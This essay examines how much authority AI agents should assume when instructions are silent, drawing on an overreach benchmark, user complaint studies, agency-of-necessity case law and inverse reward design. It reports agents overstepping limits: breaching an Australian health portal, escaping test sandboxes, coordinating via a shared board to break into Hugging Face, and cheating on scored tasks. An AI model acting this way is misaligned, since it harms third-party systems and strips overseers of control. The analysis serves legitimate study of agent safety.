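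Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If agents overstepped at random in 19% of runs, about 47% of agent-task pairs would have included at least one overreach in three attempts, but only 24.3% did. Unless overreach was much rarer in these 30 tasks than in the full set, the same agents tended to overstep on the same tasks. A developer who tests a task a few times therefore has a reasonable chance of finding the problem before users do.

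### Agents barely adjust to the stakes

Both developers tell their models to take more care when an action could do more damage. If the training worked as intended, agents should overstep much less often when overstepping is harmful. The benchmark tests this with 91 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair share the same structure, but in one of them overstepping causes direct harm, such as lost money or leaked personal data.

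Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the runs with direct harm and 20.8% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures were 16.1% and 16.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 16.3% and 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when harm was possible. The rates alone don't show whether the agents failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and carried on. Either way, the rates give little sign of the sliding scale that the developers describe.

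Hostile instructions caused less overreach than ordinary temptations. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when a planted document was meant to mislead them and in 23.5% when the pressure was innocent. Developers have worked hard to train models to resist attacks, which may explain the difference. That training may not help with an urgent email next to the ones the agent should be sorting, because the email doesn't look like an attack.

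### What the label "unauthorised" assumes

Counting overreach requires deciding which actions were unauthorised, and the benchmark's instructions usually don't specify this. In one task, a programmer asks the agent to diagnose an error in some code and consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply from the programmer's account that includes sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues count the post as overreach because the programmer hadn't authorised the agent to post. The programmer hadn't forbidden it either, so they are applying a default-deny rule.

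The default doesn't always affect whether an agent has overreached. Almost any employer would object to an agent publishing sensitive code, even if the instruction didn't mention it. In another example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and it deletes some. The word "suggest" shows that she wanted to decide. But the benchmark would also count it as overreach if an agent added a harmless reaction to its user's own proposed code change. An easy-going user who had written "and whatever else seems useful" probably wouldn't call that overreach.

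When Zhang's team produced new versions of a task, they deliberately excluded any text that would name the forbidden action or warn the agent against it. They also told the simulated user never to extend the agent's authority beyond the original instruction. A real user might have approved some of the agent's proposals.

The scoring, however, counts an action as overstepping only if it is on the contract's hidden list, so an agent could take a dozen other unrequested steps and still get a perfect score. In effect, the benchmark applies a default-permit rule with prohibitions the agent can't see. The 19.2% figure therefore probably understates overstepping for a principal who wants nothing done without permission, and overstates it for one who minds only harmful surprises.

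In one disputed run, a performer asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tier and a short memo. The human checker called this overreach because the performer had asked only for dates. The judging model did not classify it as overreach because the hidden list prohibited something much worse, a full export that included guest lists and access codes.

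The 97% agreement between the human and the model shows that they could usually tell whether an agent had done something on the list, but not that users would have minded. The labels for the 44 original cases have some outside support, because someone had already treated the agent's conduct as overreach. The other 242 tasks inherit their labels from those cases, and two people reviewed only 35 of all the tasks for quality. Two of the tested models also helped write the benchmark. GLM 5.3 drafted the contracts and GPT-5.6 Sol checked them, although GLM 5.3 had the worst results.

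Researchers could separate the agents' disposition from the benchmark's default by running every task twice, ending the instruction once with "and nothing else" and once with "and whatever else seems useful". If an agent behaved the same way under both endings, its training, rather than the user's words, would be setting the default.

### Asking and overstepping

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the odds of overreach were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. Asking was associated with less overreach for every model and harness.

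This is only an association. An agent may ask more readily in tasks where the limit is easy to notice, and in those tasks it would be less likely to overstep even if nobody replied. Models that asked more often also did not always overstep less. In the table, Claude Sonnet 5 asked slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol but overstepped more.

The timing of the questions suggests that asking may be more useful than the headline comparison implies. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked its first question only after it had overstepped. A late question can't prevent what the agent has already done, although it may help the user limit the damage.

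The simulated user is also a much better reviewer than most people. It replies at once, never tires and has instructions to refuse every listed overreach, however the agent justifies it. If real users approved as freely as the professional testers in Anthropic's study did, they would authorise some overreach that would still be just as harmful.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

An agent can also take more power than it needs while staying on the task. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite an experiment with 544 scenarios in which agents often chose a powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases.

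An agent that picks the stronger of two tools isn't necessarily overreaching, because the user may have given it both. But an agent that does this habitually will do more damage when it makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction. For example, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and they work in every project its user can reach.

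Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents choose badly partly because nothing shows them how much authority each option uses. They propose giving an agent a small budget for extra authority and showing it how much of the budget each choice would use. A choice uses more if the tool is more powerful, or if it brings the agent closer to combining sensitive data, untrusted input and a way to send information out. No budget is large enough to allow all three together. Unlisted authority would therefore draw on a limited budget, whereas the usual defaults either grant it or refuse it. They haven't tested the idea, and they note that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget, so separate software would have to enforce it.

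### What users complain about

Users can say whether an agent did what they wanted, so their reports avoid the guesswork that the benchmark requires. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories.

In 276 of the complaints, an agent had taken a consequential step without asking. That is 3.4 times the 81 complaints in which an agent had asked when it should have gone ahead. Another 498 were about agents that did more than the user wanted, for instance by changing files nobody had mentioned.

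The ratio doesn't measure how often each failure happens. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question, and the communities in the sample are mostly for programmers. Users who tire of questions can also switch them off, as many Claude Code users have done, and then have no reason to complain. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

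The survey supports the view that failing to ask is a more serious error than asking unnecessarily. Participants rated the severity of unnecessary questions at 1.9 out of 5, among the lowest of any category. They considered failing to ask both serious and hard to notice, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's view that mistaken refusals are easier to notice. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and many of them had never experienced the failure they were rating.

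The users complained 863 times that an agent had ignored an explicit instruction and 763 times that it had departed from the expected course of the work, often a plan the user had approved. These failures were a bigger problem than silence, and no default rule can prevent them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database even though a freeze on all changes made the limits of its authority clear.

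In other cases, the users were unsure what they had delegated. Wang and colleagues derived 12 types of failure from 695 incidents, including one they call "boundary violation". They first separated cases where agents went too far from cases where users couldn't tell what an agent was able to reach. They then merged the two groups, because in both the agent had gone beyond what its user understood the delegation to include. In such cases, what the agent may do depends on the default rule.

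Users who have had trouble with an agent often respond by writing longer instructions, as company lawyers did after the *Ashbury* case. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the small fix by hand. After that, the participant spelled out the limits of each task and checked the actual changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary.

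## When an agent meets a situation nobody planned for

The woman didn't mention paying bills in her note, but she could have, because bills come every month. She would not have thought of some other situations however long she spent on the note. An agent may encounter a new kind of action, a permitted action whose effects have changed, an emergency in which doing nothing causes harm, or a blocked task that it could finish only with a workaround.

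### What each default does with a surprise

Suppose the woman's email provider adds a button for signing documents electronically. Her note couldn't have covered the button, just as constitutions written before radio couldn't mention broadcasting. Default-permit would let the agent use this or any other new tool at once, while default-deny would make it wait for her permission. Waiting is safer when the button can sign contracts, but it may leave a useful tool idle for months.

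Neither default helps when the effect of a permitted action changes. The woman lets her agent archive messages. If her provider starts erasing archived mail after 30 days, archiving a message will eventually delete it, but "archive" is still on her list of permitted actions. The agent has to notice the change and connect it with her ban on deleting.

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of a real case. The testing company Irregular had given a model a fictional target to attack in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. But the environment was connected by mistake, and the target's name happened to match a real domain. The model mistook the real website for part of the test and attacked it. It had permission to attack a target of that name, but only because everyone assumed that no such target existed outside the test.

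A user can also misjudge how much a permission allows. Mint describes a technology reviewer, Matt Robb, whose Meta agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had set the permission to "Always" but expected the agent to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said the agent had stayed within its privacy controls, and promised a clearer prompt. Default-deny could not have protected Robb, because he had already granted the permission.

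In an emergency, default-deny can be the more dangerous rule. Suppose the company's storage agent sees a disk starting to fail at 3 a.m., and its instructions cover only cutting the bill. A rescue copy costs $40, and losing data that someone needs would cost $5,000. The copy saves a net $4,960 if someone needs the data and wastes $40 if nobody does, so the agent should make the copy unless it is more than 99.2% sure (4,960/5,000) that nobody needs the data. Default-deny would forbid the copy, while default-permit would allow it but would also allow the agent to buy a whole new storage system.

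When a task is blocked, an agent may not bypass a lock that the owner set, whichever default applies. If the obstacle is a broken server and no rule mentions working around it, the default determines whether the agent may do so. Agents can easily confuse a broken server with a lock because both produce an error message.

### The horse and the tomatoes

English law deals with emergencies through a doctrine called agency of necessity. It grew out of cases about ships' captains, who sometimes had to borrow money or sell cargo in a port weeks away from the owner, and judges later applied it to railways. An agent who relies on the doctrine must normally show that:

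- it could not get the principal's instructions in time;
- there was a real need to act;
- it acted in good faith for the principal's benefit;
- what it did was reasonable in the circumstances.

In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived by train at Sandy station in Bedfordshire one night, and nobody came to meet it. The station had nowhere to keep a horse, so the station master sent it to a livery stable. The owner refused to pay the stable's charges and left the horse there for months. The railway paid the £17 bill, delivered the horse and sued the owner. The Court of Exchequer made him repay the money. The railway's only other choice had been to leave the horse at the station or on the road, where it might have suffered or caused harm.

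In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), the Court of Appeal held a railway company liable for selling a grower's tomatoes without first contacting him. He had shipped them from Jersey to London via Weymouth, but bad weather delayed the ship and then a strike held up the unloading. Some of the tomatoes had gone bad by the time they were ashore, and the company's agent sold the load locally because he thought it would not reach London in a fit state. The company could have told the grower about the trouble when the ship docked, and he might have sent his own lorry.

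Besides the matter of asking the owner, the cases differ in the type of act. Stabling a horse preserves it for its owner, while selling tomatoes permanently takes away the owner's choice. The legal questions also differed, because one railway was claiming its expenses and the other was defending a sale. A court may well be more willing to award the cost of preserving something than to excuse disposing of it.

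Being unable to ask is not enough by itself. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), London fur dealers held skins for a customer in Bucharest whom they could not reach because of the First World War. They sold the skins and claimed necessity. The judge rejected the claim because the dealers could have put the furs in cold storage until the war ended.

### An agent that can always send a message

Agency of necessity may be open to an AI agent even though it can send a message in a second, because the condition is whether it can get instructions, and the principal may be asleep or on a plane. In a related case, *The Winson* (1982), salvors rescued wheat from a stranded ship and paid to store it. They had told the cargo's owner, who didn't send instructions. The House of Lords allowed them to recover the cost of storage, although communication had been possible throughout.

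The storage agent at 3 a.m. could therefore meet the conditions if the disk will fail before anyone is likely to answer. It should send its message at the first sign of trouble, as the Great Western Railway should have, and try anyone else the company has named. It should then wait as long as it safely can and choose the act that keeps the most options open. Copying the data does this, as stabling the horse did, while moving the data to a cheaper supplier and cancelling the old contract is closer to selling the tomatoes.

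The plumber's invoice falls well short of that standard. A late fee is a small loss, the woman will land in a few hours, and the bill, like the furs, can wait. If the agent found the bill on Monday and waited until Friday to ask about it, it would also have caused much of the urgency.

The American Law Institute's earlier *Restatement* (1958) adds a useful limit. In an unforeseen emergency, the agent may act to prevent substantial loss to the interests the principal has put in its charge. The storage agent is in charge of disks, but an inbox agent that reads about a burst pipe is not in charge of the house. Under this rule, the inbox agent should pass the message on as urgently as it can but not hire a builder.

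An agent that applies these tests mid-task may misjudge how urgent the situation is. A principal can reduce that risk by writing the emergency power into the mandate: "if data is at risk and nobody answers within 20 minutes, you may spend up to $100 on copies".

### A robot that meets lava

An agent can't respond sensibly to a new situation unless it recognises that the situation is new. Computer scientists studied this problem before language-model agents existed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer called Alice who builds a robot to walk to a target and expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass. In one version of the experiment, her scoring rule gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She has forgotten about lava, so a robot that takes her scores literally gives lava an arbitrary value and may walk straight into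 it.

The proposed robot treats Alice's scores as evidence of what she wants, which she supplied with a particular map in mind. It assumes that

P(written scores | true wishes) ∝ exp(*k* × *U*),

where *U* is how well, on average, the behaviour those scores produce on her map would satisfy the true wishes, and *k* reflects how good a designer the robot takes her to be. Her map contains no lava. *U* is therefore the same whether she hates lava or loves it, and her scores provide no evidence either way. The robot detects novelty as this remaining uncertainty about what Alice wants.

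At each step, the robot then assumes the ground has the lowest value consistent with any wishes that are still plausible. If lava could be worth anything from −5 to +5, the robot counts it as −5 and takes a longer route to avoid it.

The method worked reliably in simple tests on a grid where 5% of the squares were lava. In some of these tests, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a row of 50 numbers. The method did worse when software first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the familiar labels made it harder for the robot to work out how unsure it should be about lava. An inbox agent that files the new signing button under "replying to messages" could likewise miss that the button is new.

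This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also walk around "a giant pot of gold". The robot also needs a baseline to compare its options with, and the choice of baseline works much like a default. If the baseline is staying where it started, the robot tends to stay put when it is unsure, but if the baseline is what it would have met on Alice's map, it looks for a familiar-looking route. The second baseline did better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, although they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

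They thought the key to doing better was to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined it with cautious planning. If the robot asks, Alice can tell it that gold is fine, though answering takes some of her time.

### An agent that assumes the worst

The robot in the Lavaland grid doesn't know what its designer wants. An agent may also not know what its actions will do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent for that problem. The agent keeps many models of how the world might work and weights each by how well it fits the agent's experience. The probable models agree about what familiar actions will do, but they may disagree about an untried action, and the agent judges that action by the worst of their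 predictions.

A number *β* sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability is greater than *β*. It then picks the plan whose worst case across those models is least bad. Suppose the inbox agent thinks it 70% likely that the plumber's bill is still owed, 20% that the woman has paid in cash, 8% that she disputes it and 2% that it is a fraud. With *β* at 65%, the agent considers only the first possibility and pays. With *β* at 95%, it considers the first three and leaves the bill alone, because paying £180 by mistake is worse than a £20 late fee.

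Pessimism alone would stop the agent from learning anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a plausible model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

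They prove that the agent's results eventually match or exceed the mentor's and that the chance of it deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They also prove that designers can make the agent very unlikely to be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if they can't define that event precisely. If nobody has ever sent the woman's passwords to a stranger, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will, unless the mentor does it first. The guarantee ends once the event has happened, so a single mistake by the mentor removes the protection.

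The agent's caution has drawbacks. Cohen and Hutter accept that nobody could compute its decisions exactly in general, and they cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The guarantee also covers good events that have never happened before, so a very pessimistic agent would avoid being the first to rescue a failing disk. The model also assumes that a mentor is always available to choose an action, but the storage company's staff are asleep.

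### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that couldn't finish a research task hacked an Australian government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site.

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

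The agent had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then went to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and got into the non-public part. There it ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

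OpenAI's descriptions suggest that the models did something it had not given them permission to do, rather than something it had expressly forbidden. The statement refers to actions "that we had not authorised", and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling lawmakers that the models used the sites in ways they "were not directed to". If OpenAI's instructions had been the only rules in force, these actions would arguably have been allowed under default-permit, where an agent may do whatever is not forbidden.

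But the portal's owner had rules too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the site's blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'", and that his deputy, Richard Marles, compared the breach to scaling a fence. Australian law also prohibits computer intrusion, although according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, a government taskforce still had to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. The blocks were enough to forbid the act under either default. OpenAI could not have authorised it either, because a principal can't consent to the use of someone else's computer.

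The doctrine of agency of necessity would not have covered the detour, because a failed task is not an emergency, however strongly the agent's training inclines it to finish. Nobody would have suffered if the agent had reported that it couldn't find the figure.

Some of what OpenAI's agents did on other Australian sites is harder to classify. At the Victorian health department, they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and reporting settings. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be open. A public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales returned technical logs along with its statistics. OpenAI mentions no refusal in either case. The default matters here because a rule of "published tables only" would have stopped the agents, while a default-permit rule would have let them read whatever a public tool returned.

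Afterwards OpenAI cut these research environments off from the live internet and gave the models stored copies of web pages. It also paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models, and said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Stored pages apply default-deny to the agent's capabilities, so they would prevent the detour even if the model attempted it. They may also cause some false denials, since a portal that builds tables on request is hard to copy in advance.

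A system's owners can't correct an agent's judgment of what is allowed there if they don't know it accessed the system. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't report it to the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which the later statement contradicts. Officials took the portal offline on 15 September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, and the government was considering making it mandatory to report such incidents.

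### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This time the agents' limits were already in place, and some agents recognised that they might be exceeding them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a difficult test of their ability to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had given them neither internet access nor a way to communicate with one another, but they worked around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Default-deny was already in force, and the agents defeated the software meant to enforce it.

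OpenAI published some of the agents' private reasoning. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the intended scope, but weighed this against the chance of a solution. Another reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. An agent can't get authority from another agent that has none. The deadline didn't create a necessity either, because nothing would have been destroyed when the six minutes ran out.

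A July report in Fortune (2026) was more charitable. It suggested that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. That could be true of many of the agents, but the reasoning OpenAI published a month later shows that at least some of them saw the problem. For those agents, a clearer rule would probably have made little difference.

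The agents also seldom gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. OpenAI describes these as difficult tasks "without a safe exit". Most agents already had the right answer by cheating but kept going because they believed the scoring would also check their method. It didn't, so the extra intrusion gained them nothing. If the agents could have reported a task as impossible and received some credit for honesty, they might have had less reason to look for a way around it.

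The outside evidence is incomplete because OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has since promised stronger isolation, more monitoring of the models' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements during training. These measures address agents that cross limits, which is a different problem from agents facing situations their instructions don't cover.

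### Adding to the list afterwards

A principal may want to allow some actions she didn't foresee, and she needs a way to permit them without giving up default-deny. The European Union has a procedure for this. The Union has only the powers its member states confer on it by treaty, and the states keep the rest. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies when the Union needs to act to achieve one of its objectives but "the Treaties have not provided the necessary powers".

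The European Commission, the Union's executive, must propose the measure and alert the national parliaments to it. The European Parliament must consent, and the Council, where the governments sit, must agree unanimously. The measure must fall within the policies the treaties define. It can't harmonise national laws where the treaties rule that out, and it can't pursue the aims of the common foreign and security policy.

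The procedure can fill a gap in the list but can't turn the list into a general power. In 1996 the Court of Justice held that an earlier version of the article could not be used to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because joining would have amended the treaty in substance without the amendment procedure. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court required the German parliament to approve each use of the article before the government could vote for it in the Council.

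Under a similar procedure, an AI agent could propose an unlisted action that serves a goal its principal has already set. The agent would have to show that no existing permission covers the action and get her approval before acting. Her express prohibitions would still apply. Agency law also lets a principal ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, but if she did this often, her agent might reasonably conclude that it could act first and seek approval later.

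Governments take too long to agree unanimously in an emergency, and even a single principal may not answer before a disk fails. The procedure suits new kinds of action, such as the signing button, where waiting does little harm. It can also reveal what the list lacks. The treaty of 1957 did not mention the environment, so in 1979 the Council used the earlier version of the article to pass a law protecting wild birds. After several such measures, the member states added environmental policy to the treaty in 1987. If the woman's agent has asked three times to sign for a parcel, she can likewise add "sign for parcels" to her list and leave contracts off it.
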